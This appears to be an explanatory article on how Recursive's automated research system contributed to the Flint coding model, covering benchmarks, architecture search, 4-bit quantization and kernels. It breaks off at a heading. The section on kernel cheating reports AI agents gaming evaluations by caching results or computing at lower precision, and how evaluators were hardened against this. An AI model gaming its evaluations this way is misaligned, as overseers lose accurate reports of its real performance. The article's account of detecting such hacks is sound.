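# How Recursive's AI system designed and built the Flint coding model

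## Recursive, Flint and the stages of building a language model

Flint is a language model for writing and repairing computer code. The startup Recursive Superintelligence, known as Recursive, released it on 21 October 2026 as a free download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so programmers can work offline and keep private code on one machine. According to Recursive's announcement, *Introducing Flint*, it generates more than 125 tokens (chunks of text or code, often words or parts of words) a second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip. Recursive advises users to split complex tasks into smaller ones and give explicit instructions, since Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models they are used to.

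Flint attracted attention mainly because of how Recursive made it. The company has an automated research system, the Eureka Machine, which proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Recursive wrote that this system "helped develop nearly every part" of the technology behind Flint, including the data, training methods, computing infrastructure and the software that runs the finished model. The company said a "small team of people and agents" built Flint from scratch in less than four months. "From scratch" normally means that training starts from random numbers rather than another developer's finished model. If the four months ended at the release, the work began in late June 2026 at the earliest.

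The timing of Flint's release added to the interest in it. A week earlier, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reported in *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* that investors had put more than $3 billion in six months into startups that hope to build self-improving AI. It concluded that none of these companies had yet made the full self-improvement loop work and that Recursive, despite its valuation, had produced no verifiable results. Flint gave outsiders a model from Recursive that they could download and test. In *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Constantin (2026) discussed the release alongside some researchers' fear that self-improving AI could escape human control.

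That title goes further than Recursive did. Recursive's phrase "helped develop nearly every part" describes how many parts of the work the system contributed to, while the title's "built largely by AI" describes how much of the work it did. A system that made one useful change at each stage would fit the first description but fall well short of the second.

### The company

Recursive worked in stealth, without publicity, until 13 May 2026. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) suggests that the company was founded around the start of that year. It had offices in San Francisco and London and fewer than 30 employees, mostly researchers and engineers.

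Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive and one of its eight co-founders, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the AI search engine You.com. Tim Rocktäschel is a professor of AI at University College London and a former principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Yuandong Tian was a research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and worked there on reinforcement learning and the reasoning of language models. Josh Tobin came from OpenAI, and Alexey Dosovitskiy is an author of the Vision Transformer, a 2020 design that changed how researchers build image-recognition systems. The others are Jeff Clune, Caiming Xiong and Tim Shi. Clune's earlier work is the most directly relevant to the company's method. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by GV, one of the lead investors, notes that four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine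 paper with Clune. That paper describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the new versions.

Recursive raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and The Next Web names the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD among the other investors. Recursive tuned Flint for Nvidia's RTX Spark computers as well as Apple's. Nvidia has published its own figure for the resulting gain in speed, but as an investor it has an interest in the result.

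In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the company had already committed about two-thirds of its funding to a single multi-year computing contract with Amazon's cloud business, and that Recursive called this the smallest such deal it would sign. Spending that share on computing suits a company that does its research by running large numbers of experiments.

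The plan behind the spending was public from the start. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* summarises it as first building AI that improves AI, then extending the approach to other sciences. In its statement, GV already called the engine that the team intended to build a "Eureka machine", which the team would then apply to problems such as drug discovery and battery chemistry. Recursive now uses that name for its system and has since described building Flint as a practical test of it.

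### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token based on the scores, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, that it uses to turn tokens into scores.

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Flint is instead a mixture of experts: most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains the mechanism using Marin 535B-A23B, a much larger model whose designers document their work in public. When a token reaches one of these layers, a trained router selects a few experts to process it. The layer multiplies each expert's output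 by a weight, then combines the weighted outputs into one result and passes it on.

Flint has 256 of these routed experts in each such layer and uses six of them for any one token. It also has one shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router selects. In the usual form of the design, the output of a layer for a token x is

S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₆E₆(x),

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₆ are the six that the router chose, and g₁ to g₆ are the weights it gave them.

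*田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews two days after the release, gives these expert counts and a total of 39.8 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. It wrongly credits Tian with YOLO, an image-recognition algorithm, so its details need a second source. The Japanese site Local Model Watch gives the same figures for total parameters, active parameters and experts in the revised version, Flint 1.1. Its article, *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026), summarises the model card, the technical description that developers publish with a model.

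According to its model card, Flint 1.1 has 49 layers, two of them dense and 47 with experts, so each token passes through 282 of the 12,032 routed experts. The vocabulary contains 150,144 tokens, and the model handles only text. In 35 of the layers, it can use only the previous 512 tokens, which saves computation on long inputs. The other 14 layers use everything before the current token. The prompt and output together are limited to 262,144 tokens. For the original Flint, Recursive gave a maximum of 512,000 but recommended staying within 256,000.

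The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters determines how much the chip must read and calculate for each token. All 39.8 billion of Flint's parameters have to be in memory, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token. Developers commonly store a newly trained model at two bytes per parameter, which for Flint comes to about 80 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. The 2.5 billion active parameters take up about 5 gigabytes at the same precision. This design makes Flint fast for its size but no smaller, so fitting it on a laptop required a separate compression step.

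The figure of 2.5 billion depends on a counting convention. It includes the output layer, the model's last layer, which scores all 150,144 possible next tokens, but leaves out most of the table the model uses to look up incoming tokens. Without the output layer, the active part is about 2.2 billion, so that layer makes up roughly an eighth of what the chip reads for each token.

### The stages of building a model

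Developers begin with the **architecture**, which sets how many layers the model has, how wide they are, how many experts there are, and how many of those each token uses. Training a full-size model for every candidate is seldom practical, so they train small versions and project which design will give the best quality within a given constraint. For Flint, the constraint that mattered was speed on a laptop. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, shows how open these choices are. Marin uses eight of 384 experts per token, compared with Flint's six of 256. It has two shared experts, compared with Flint's one, and no dense layers at the start. Dial attributes Marin's design to both experiments and judgment calls.

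Choosing the **data** means deciding which text and code to collect, what to filter out, and in what proportions to mix the rest. Developers often compare mixtures by training a small model on each. The mixture for a coding model has to include a lot of code, but also enough ordinary prose for the model to interpret users' requests.

**Pretraining** is the longest and most expensive stage. The model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and after every batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of Flint 1.1's 150,144 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Marin's run covered 18 trillion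 tokens in batches of 46.1 million, or about 390,000 adjustments.

The decisions at this stage make up the training recipe. They include the optimizer, which is the rule for turning errors into adjustments, and the learning rate, which sets the size of those adjustments. Dial gives a fitted formula for Marin's learning rate, which falls as the model gets wider and the run gets longer, and rises with the square root of the batch size. A poor choice can waste much of an expensive run, so developers look for such formulas before they start.

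In **mid-training**, developers switch to more carefully selected data, often with more code and mathematics, and teach the model to handle longer inputs. They judge the result by benchmark scores as well as loss. The boundary between pretraining and mid-training is a matter of convention. For example, Dial's record of the Marin run lists two changes of data mixture and two extensions of the input length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000, all as part of pretraining.

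**Post-training** turns a model that continues text into one that carries out tasks. Developers show the model worked examples and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In coding, the check can be software tests that the model's solution must pass. Developers choose the tasks, the rewards, and the harnesses the model practises with. A harness is the software that gives a coding model its tools and runs its steps. Developers measure success at this stage by the share of new tasks the model completes.

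**Evaluation** runs alongside all of these stages, and developers must choose its settings, which affect the score. In its tests of Flint as a coding agent, Recursive allowed up to five hours per task and averaged the results of at least five attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model works through a computer's command line with internet access, Recursive counted solutions that the model had looked up as failures. A good evaluation predicts how the model will perform in real use. Developers who consult the same benchmark at every step risk fitting the model to that benchmark, which makes its scores less predictive.

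The last two stages concern the finished weights. The first is **compression**, which for a model like Flint relies on quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers choose how many bits to give each part of the model by comparing the benchmark points lost with the memory saved. Local Model Watch lists a version of Flint 1.1 that averages about 4.7 bits per weight, takes up about 29% as much space as the 16-bit original and fits on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The second stage is the **code that runs the model**, especially its kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. Engineers decide how to divide and order the calculations, measure the tokens per second and check that the output is still correct.

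An automated research system depends on the results of its trials, and some stages of building a model produce results much faster than others. Timing a new kernel takes seconds, and comparing its output with the old kernel's shows whether it still calculates correctly. Judging a data mixture may take a long training run and several benchmarks. With the same computing budget, the Eureka Machine could therefore try far more kernels than mixtures, so its help with "nearly every part" of Flint may have been very uneven.

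### Where the evidence comes from

Before it described Flint, Recursive published the Eureka Machine's results on a set of test problems. These results are evidence of what the system can do when the task and the score are fixed in advance. The launch post is the company's own account of building Flint. It covers architecture, quantization and kernels in much more detail than data, optimizers and training recipes, which it mentions only in general terms.

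Anyone can inspect the released weights and count the 256 experts, but the weights don't show whether a person or a program chose that number. Tests of the finished model don't show who designed it either, since a skilled team could have built a good coding model without an automated system. Other groups' experiments with AI systems that do AI research help in judging how plausible Recursive's account is, though they involve different systems and mostly smaller tasks than building a whole model.

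## The research system and its tests on public benchmarks

Recursive first published results from its automated research system on 11 June 2026, four months before it released Flint. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the system works and reports three tests on public benchmarks. Socher (2026) presented the same results on 1 July at a conference for AI engineers, in a talk of the same title. According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of posts about AI agents, Socher called the June system version 0.1 of the Eureka Machine. Since work on Flint began in late June at the earliest, the tests show roughly what the system could do when that work started.

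### The research loop

The loop has five steps. The system proposes an idea, for example a change to the code that trains a small language model. It then implements the idea, runs an experiment, validates the result, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. In the talk, Socher summarized these steps as ideation, implementation and validation. He compared the process with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which people propose theories and keep the ones that survive testing.

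The system runs many threads of research over long periods, keeps useful context from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. For example, one thread might find a better learning-rate schedule and another a better attention layer. Each change improves the original code, but the two may overlap or interfere with each other, so the merged version needs its own test.

Before the system counts a better score as progress, it checks whether the gain came from variance or a reward hack. The same code scores slightly differently with each new random seed because training uses random numbers. A search that tries many variants will therefore tend to pick lucky ones. If 100 variants were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution, the best score would still be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Rerunning the best variant with new seeds shows how much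 of its lead was due to luck.

A reward hack raises the measured score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Testing with new seeds does not help against hacks, because a hack can work every time. The remedy is to inspect the code or close the loophole in the evaluator.

Recursive did not name the language models that propose ideas and write code inside the system, or say how much computing the searches used. Socher gave only durations, a little more than "a day or two" for the first test and a couple of days for the third. By contrast, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) names the two coding agents in a similar experiment and reports about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much of Recursive's success came from the design of its loop and how much from strong underlying models or a very large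 number of attempts.

Recursive released artifacts from the runs so that others can inspect the system's outputs and build on them. Huxiu was therefore too harsh when it said in October that the company had produced no verifiable results.

Recursive's staff also had a large part in these tests. They chose the benchmarks, looking for fast experiments, clear metrics, fairly low variance and evaluators that they could harden against reward hacks. They also decided which earlier results to compare against and worked with Nvidia to check the system's kernels. The system carried out the search that led from the starting code to the final version.

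### NanoChat: the best model in five minutes

The first test used NanoChat autoresearch, a task set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The goal is to train a small language model for five minutes on a single graphics chip (GPU) so that it predicts unseen text as well as possible. The five minutes exclude start-up and compilation. The score is in bits per byte, which is the usual loss converted so that it no longer depends on how a model splits text into tokens:

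bits per byte = L / (n × ln 2),

where L is the average loss per token and n is the average number of bytes in a token. Lower is better.

Karpathy's system had already worked on the task overnight. A community project, autoresearch@home, then brought together several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents to improve on the result. Recursive took the community's best solution, removed what it described as minor reward hacks, and trained the model with 10 random seeds, getting a mean score of 0.9372 bits per byte. The Eureka Machine started from the same initial code as Karpathy's system and reached 0.9109, 2.8% lower. Recursive also reported that its solution matched the quality of Karpathy's overnight result in roughly 1.3 times less training time than the community's best solution.

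The system searched on Nvidia's H100 chips. Recursive then moved the finished solution to a newer B200 to compare it fairly with the public results, so the hardware doesn't explain the lead. The exact margin depends a little on Recursive's judgement, because the company decided what counted as a hack in its rivals' code, and removing a hack usually makes a score worse.

No single change accounted for the improvement. The best solutions combined changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the compiler settings and several other parts of the training code. One of the largest gains came from giving the model a cheap memory for short sequences of tokens. In a language model's attention layers, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions in the form of lists of numbers called values. The starting code already added to these values a learned entry for each token. The Eureka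 Machine extended this to pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) and to triples (trigrams). In simplified form, the new value at position t is

v′ₜ = vₜ + gₜ × (B[xₜ₋₁, xₜ] + C[xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ]),

where vₜ is the old value, the x's are tokens, B and C are tables of learned entries for pairs and triples, and gₜ is a gate, a learned number that controls how much the extra information counts.

A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100 million possible pairs, so a full table of them would be enormous. The system used hashing to keep the tables small. A fixed formula assigns each pair or triple to one of a limited number of rows, so some combinations share a row. Looking up a row takes very little time, which matters when the training run lasts five minutes. Slower methods, such as extra attention, could supply similar information but would leave time for fewer training steps.

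Socher presented this as a novel idea and as evidence that the system does more than tune settings. The second claim is well supported, since adding the tables changes the model's structure. The idea is less novel than he suggested, because contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a neighbouring competition, had already used hashed bigrams. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a "Bigram Hash Embedding" among the speedrun's earlier records, where it cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. The system may have done useful but ordinary research by extending a known technique to triples and finding a good place for it in a different model.

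Karpathy's starting code already contained much human design work, so Recursive also tried a much weaker starting point, a plain Transformer (the standard design for language models) with AdamW (a standard optimizer). The system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344 on a B200, again beating the community's best solution, but by only 0.0028. This result was 0.0235 worse than the one from Karpathy's code, a gap nearly as large as the system's lead over the community in the main test. This suggests that the human work in the starting code still mattered.

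This second run shows that the system can put together a competitive training method almost from nothing, but not that it worked the method out for itself. Recursive pointed out that the underlying language models may already have learned many public techniques, including some that the autoresearch@home community used or created. The system did more than reproduce the community's solution, though, because its final solution differed in several ways.

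### The NanoGPT speedrun

The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, rather than train the best model in a fixed time as in the first test. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires the code to train a model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may not change the training or test data. Because loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the mean loss meets the target. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes.

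By June 2026, 83 record-setting contributions had brought the time down to 79.7 seconds. Recursive reported 77.5 seconds, a gain of 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%, when most of the easy improvements had already been made. In May, three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The next record on Brunborg's list took off another 1.5 seconds. Recursive fairly describes its gain as similar to or larger than recent human contributions.

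Recursive measured the time of 77.5 seconds itself. The company's released files list 77.3 seconds on eight H100s rented from the cloud provider Modal, and official timing was still pending according to a write-up of Socher's talk. Brunborg's list goes from 79.68 seconds to 79.2 and then to 76.26, with no entry at either of Recursive's times, so the result either never entered the official sequence or entered it with a different time.

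Other contestants soon beat it by a wide margin. A series of smaller gains brought the record down to 67.56 seconds. A large set of changes, including a table of hashed token sequences with 84.6 million rows, then cut it to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October 2026, Herman Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model. These processors build a lookup table from the training data that records which tokens follow each sequence of tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The improvement is largest on text that repeats only occasionally, which is hard for a language model to learn. The test data include passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens used to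 build the table. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary text and short stock phrases.

Brunborg's step saved 33.2 seconds, 15 times as much as Recursive's. Both the Eureka Machine, in June, and the earlier human contestants in the speedrun had missed this much larger improvement. The system had matched the pace of good incremental work on a problem that many people were already working on, but its result is no evidence that it could find the kind of idea that changes how people approach the problem.

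### Kernels and the 18% figure

The third test was on SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's benchmark for writing fast kernels. Lin, Modi and colleagues (*SOL-ExecBench*, 2026) built it from 235 pieces of computation taken from 124 AI models. For each piece, contestants write a kernel that produces correct results on a B200 chip as quickly as possible.

SOL stands for "speed of light", Nvidia's term for the shortest time that the hardware allows. A chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the limit is whichever takes longer. One of the benchmark's problems involves moving about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the limit.

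The score compares a kernel's running time K with this limit L and with the time B of a baseline program:

S = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L)).

A kernel scores 0.5 if it is as fast as the baseline, 1 if it reaches the limit, and zero if it gives wrong results. The Eureka Machine raised the average over all 235 problems from 0.699, the best on the public leaderboard, to 0.754. This reduced the gap to a perfect score by 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246.

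The 18% refers to the score, not the running time. If a kernel's limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, the formula simplifies to S = 50/K. A score of 0.699 then means 71.5 microseconds and 0.754 means 66.3, so the kernel runs in about 7% less time. The limit is also a theoretical estimate that real hardware may not be able to reach. If it can't, a perfect score is impossible and there is less room for improvement than the score suggests.

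Socher's slides break the results down by type of kernel:

| Type of kernel | Problems | Leaderboard best | Eureka Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Several operations combined | 82 | 0.637 | 0.724 |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 0.771 | 0.809 |
| Standard operations for running language models | 26 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| All | 235 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

More than half of the total gain came from kernels that combine several operations. These kernels have more parts to reorder or merge, and their previous best scores were the lowest. The lead was only 0.015 on the standard operations for running language models, which specialists had already worked on heavily.

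No one on Recursive's team had specialised in writing kernels for Nvidia chips, so this result is the most striking of the three as a sign of what the system can do without expert guidance. It is also directly relevant to Flint, because Recursive needed fast kernels for the model. Without specialists, however, the team found it harder to tell whether a very fast kernel was legitimate.

### How a kernel can cheat

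One hack that Lin and colleagues found reuses a stored result instead of repeating the calculation at every call. The benchmark's evaluator first calls a kernel to check its output against a reference, then calls it many more times to measure its speed. The hacked kernel calculates the result once, during the correctness check, and stores it under the memory address of the input. At each timed call it finds the same address and returns a copy of the stored result, so the output is correct and the measured time is very short. The hack would save no time in real use, where the input keeps changing.

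Nvidia's team changed the evaluator to prevent this. It now copies the inputs before each timed call and shifts them by 256 bytes, so that a stored address no longer matches. It also checks correctness several times with new random inputs, which exposes a kernel that keeps returning an old answer. A language model checks the submitted code for subtler versions of the trick. The benchmark also treats any time below the theoretical limit as a reason for an audit, which can catch a kernel that copies an old result faster than the hardware could do the real calculation.

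Such hacks are common enough to distort results. Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agents on the benchmark, and the checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 67 reused stored output. The most common hack, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the problem required and then convert the result back.

Those figures come from Nvidia's agents, and Recursive's system may have cheated more or less often. Socher said that the team worked with Nvidia to look for reward hacks and that the kernels "eventually" checked out, but he did not say how many had failed before then. Nvidia's help makes the score more credible because it designed the benchmark and knows its weaknesses well. But Nvidia is also an investor in Recursive, so it is not fully independent.

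### From benchmarks to a whole model

In all three tests, the system tried to improve one number that it could measure with little compute. A NanoChat trial takes five minutes of training on one chip, so a single chip can complete up to 288 trials a day. A speedrun attempt takes less than a minute and a half on eight chips, plus the time to prepare the code. With trials this short, a system can succeed even if most of its ideas fail, as long as it recognises the few that work.

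The tests covered only some of the work that goes into a model like Flint. They give good evidence that the system could improve kernels and the design and training of small models. They give much less evidence about choosing data, which the speedrun's rules don't allow contestants to change, and none about post-training.

Flint also has about 320 times as many parameters as the speedrun's first model, which had 124 million. Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an early version of the speedrun code matched an older model's results on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that developers would use methods from this kind of speedrun to train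 real models.

A benchmark also has a preset goal. To build Flint, someone had to decide what a good coding model for a laptop should do, how much quality to give up for speed, and which small experiments to trust before starting a long and expensive training run. People made those kinds of decisions in the June tests, so the tests cannot show whether the Eureka Machine could make them.

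## How the system chose Flint's architecture, compressed it and made it fast

Recursive describes in some detail how its system searched for Flint's architecture, compressed the trained weights and wrote kernels to run them. All three steps were meant to produce fast output on a laptop. Calculating how many bytes of weights the chip must read for each token helps show how much each step could contribute.

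### The memory limit on speed

During decoding, when the model generates its output one token after another, the chip reads every active weight from memory for each new token. It can't hold on to them between tokens, because its fast on-chip storage has room for only a small fraction. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, since the chip uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. Memory therefore sets an upper limit on speed:

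tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token.

The M4 Pro chip has a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, according to Apple's specification. In Flint's compressed format, each weight takes up about 4.5 bits, so 2.5 billion active parameters take up 2.5 × 4.5 / 8, or about 1.41 gigabytes. Dividing the bandwidth by this size gives a limit of about 194 tokens a second. The table compares this with a model that has 3 billion active parameters, as Recursive's starting design did, and with uncompressed 16-bit weights.

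| Active parameters | Bits per weight | Gigabytes read per token | Limit on an M4 Pro, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 6.00 | 46 |
| 2.5 billion | 16 | 5.00 | 55 |
| 3 billion | 4.5 | 1.69 | 162 |
| 2.5 billion | 4.5 | 1.41 | 194 |

Compression raises the limit by a factor of 3.6, and the smaller number of active parameters raises it by a factor of 1.2.

杨 reports that Recursive measured 131.22 tokens a second on an M4 Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory, which is 68% of the limit. At that speed, each token takes 7.6 milliseconds. Reading the weights at the full rated bandwidth would take 5.2 milliseconds, so about 2.5 milliseconds go to things the estimate doesn't include. Memory rarely reaches its full rated speed, and the chip also has to unpack the compressed weights, start its kernels, wait for the router to select experts and pick the next token.

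The estimate also leaves out the data the chip reads for text the model has already processed. For every earlier token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the chip reads again at each step. Local Model Watch lists a configuration of Flint 1.1 that implies 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, or 2,048 bytes if each number is stored in 16 bits. Across the 14 layers whose attention covers the whole text, this adds up to about 29 kilobytes per token.

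After 1,000 tokens, the keys and values add about 5% to the data read for each token. After 49,000 tokens, they add as much as the weights, and at 128,000 the speed limit falls from 194 tokens a second to about 53. It would fall to 19 if all 49 layers looked back over the whole text, instead of 35 of them using a short window. Recursive gives its headline speeds for short contexts, where the keys and values slow the model least.

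### The architecture search

Recursive began with a design that had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The Eureka Machine then varied the expert configuration (the number, size and use of the experts) and the width. Width usually means the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The search ended with about 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active.

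The total therefore rose by about 14% while the active part fell by 17%. Raising the total doesn't slow down decoding, and a model with more experts can store more about particular programming languages and libraries, which can make up for less computation per token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the additional parameters need 2.7 gigabytes of memory, a small addition on a laptop that already has room for the other 20 gigabytes.

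Each of Flint's experts has about 3.15 million parameters, calculated from the published totals. Flint has 39.8 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active, leaving 37.3 billion inactive. About 0.3 billion of the inactive parameters are in the table that looks up incoming tokens, and the rest belong to the 250 unused experts in each of the 47 expert layers. Using one fewer expert per layer saves 148 million active parameters, so going from eight experts per token to six would account for more than half of the reduction from 3 billion to 2.5 billion. Recursive has not said which combination of changes it made.

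The resulting design is close to what human designers have chosen elsewhere. Flint uses 2.3% of its routed experts for each token, and the openly documented Marin model uses 2.1%. The search refined a familiar kind of design for a particular type of hardware.

### How small runs can predict a large model

Recursive writes that the chosen architecture "was projected to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance" among those the system tested. Speed is fairly easy to project because a model with random weights runs about as fast as a trained one of the same shape. The system could therefore have timed full-size candidates without training them.

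Coding performance is much harder to project, because it depends on training. Developers usually train small versions of each candidate at several sizes and fit a curve to the losses. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing used for training, E is the loss that would remain however long the training went on, and A and α describe how large the removable part is and how quickly it shrinks.

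Designs need to be tested at several sizes because their ranking can change with scale. Suppose that two designs, X and Y, both have E = 1.6. Design X has A = 0.90 and α = 0.10, while design Y has A = 0.95 and α = 0.11. In the smallest run, where C = 1, X has a loss of 2.50 and Y has a loss of 2.55. Y improves faster and overtakes X at about 220 times the compute. At 1,000 times the compute, Y has a loss of 2.044 and X has a loss of 2.051. A developer who ran only the smallest test would pick the wrong design, and the final gap is so small that a slight error in either α could reverse the ranking.

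Small models solve almost none of the tasks in an agentic coding benchmark, so developers can't use their scores to tell a good design from a bad one. Instead, they tend to measure loss on code and assume that a lower loss will later mean better coding. Each candidate design also needs a suitable learning rate, or the comparison will favour whichever one happens to fit the existing settings.

Recursive has not said how it made its own projection. It doesn't give the sizes of the trial models, the number of candidates or a fitted curve, and it doesn't report training a full-size version of the starting design for comparison. Flint's benchmark scores show that the chosen architecture can support a good coding model, but it isn't known whether that architecture was better than the alternatives, or by how much.

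Recursive only partly explains who did what at this step. It writes that "we" started by looking for an architecture that would run faster by activating fewer parameters, so the goal already specified the main way to reach it. The company credits the Eureka Machine with exploring the configurations, but doesn't say who selected the starting design or who approved the final one.

The search also needed a rule for weighing coding performance against speed. If one design is 10% faster and another solves 1% more tasks, this rule determines which ranks higher. A search system can apply the rule to any number of candidates, but the rule depends on a view of what users want from a laptop model.

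### Storing weights in four bits

After training, Recursive compressed Flint into NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Four bits have only 16 patterns, which NVFP4 uses to represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover the very different sizes of real weights, the format gives every block of 16 weights a shared multiplier, called a scale.

For example, suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, the software stores it as 6, since 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A weight of 0.047 in the same block would need the value 2.35, which the format doesn't have. The software rounds it to 2, so the model later uses 0.04, an error of about 15%. A single large weight therefore makes the other 15 weights in the block less precise, because the whole block has to use a larger scale.

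The files of another compressed model, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4*, show the layout. Each byte holds two weights, each block of 16 weights has an 8-bit scale, and each weight matrix has one 32-bit scale. A block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The 32-bit scale adds a negligible amount per weight because the whole matrix shares it.

Socher said that low-bit storage had shrunk Flint by 71% with almost no loss in quality, according to a TechCrunch report that Constantin cites. That reduction is about right for a model stored almost entirely in NVFP4. At 16 bits each, 39.8 billion parameters take up 79.6 gigabytes. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits, they would take up 22.4 gigabytes, which is 71.9% less, or 71.3% less if the table for incoming tokens stays at 16 bits.

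It is also an ordinary figure for 4-bit compression of a model like this. Local Model Watch describes a 4-bit version of Flint 1.1 that is also about 71% smaller than the original, though it uses a different format and was made by an outside group with an automatic conversion tool. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* documents a smaller reduction of 62.9%, from 55.56 to 20.59 gigabytes, because that version keeps several parts of the model at full precision. The harder part of Socher's claim is that Flint lost almost no quality.

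### Why the output layer matters so much

The Qwen version deliberately leaves some parts, including the output layer, at full precision. The compressed model in olka-fi's *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4* is similar. It uses 4-bit weights only in the routed experts, which hold about 95% of all weights, and keeps everything sensitive to quality at 16 bits. So Recursive was right that storing the output layer in 4 bits goes against common practice.

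Developers have good reason for caution, because rounding errors in the output layer directly affect the scores for the next token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which one ranks higher, and in code one wrong token can break a program. Errors in an early layer pass through many later layers, which training can make fairly tolerant of small disturbances.

This precaution would slow a dense model only slightly. Flint's output layer has about 0.3 billion parameters, and keeping a layer of that size at 16 bits instead of 4.5 would add about 0.43 gigabytes to the data read for each token. A dense model with 27 billion parameters reads roughly 15 gigabytes per token at 4.5 bits, so the addition would slow it by about 3%.

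Flint reads 1.41 gigabytes per token when all its weights are stored at 4.5 bits. A 16-bit output layer would raise that by 31%, to 1.84 gigabytes, and lower the speed limit from 194 tokens a second to 149. The output layer alone would then account for a third of the weight data read. An 8-bit output layer would lower the limit to 178 tokens a second.

The effect on file size is small by comparison, because 0.43 gigabytes is about 2% of a compressed file of 22 or 23 gigabytes. The size reduction would still round to 71% with both the output layer and the table for incoming tokens at 16 bits, so readers can't tell from Socher's figure how Recursive stored the output layer.

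The same gap between size and speed appears in the 4-bit version of Flint 1.1. Local Model Watch reports that this version keeps the smaller parts outside the routed experts, such as attention and the shared experts, in an 8-bit format. These parts make up only about 5% of the model, so the file still averages 4.71 bits per weight. But the routed experts supply only about 0.9 billion of the 2.5 billion parameters active for each token. If the output layer is also in the 8-bit format, the weights the chip reads for each token average about 7 bits each and total about 2.2 gigabytes, which would limit an M4 Pro to about 124 tokens a second.

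Recursive's reported 131 is slightly above that limit. Unless its software produced more than one token per pass, its version must also store many of the weights outside the experts at lower precision. The reported speed fits Recursive's account better than it fits ordinary 4-bit compression, though the output layer could still use more than 4 bits per weight.

Recursive credits the Eureka Machine directly with this decision, writing that "it quantized the output layer (lm_head) to 4 bits." The benefit was easy to calculate, but the change risked reducing accuracy, so it made sense only if the system could find a way to recover what was lost.

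### Recovering accuracy by distillation

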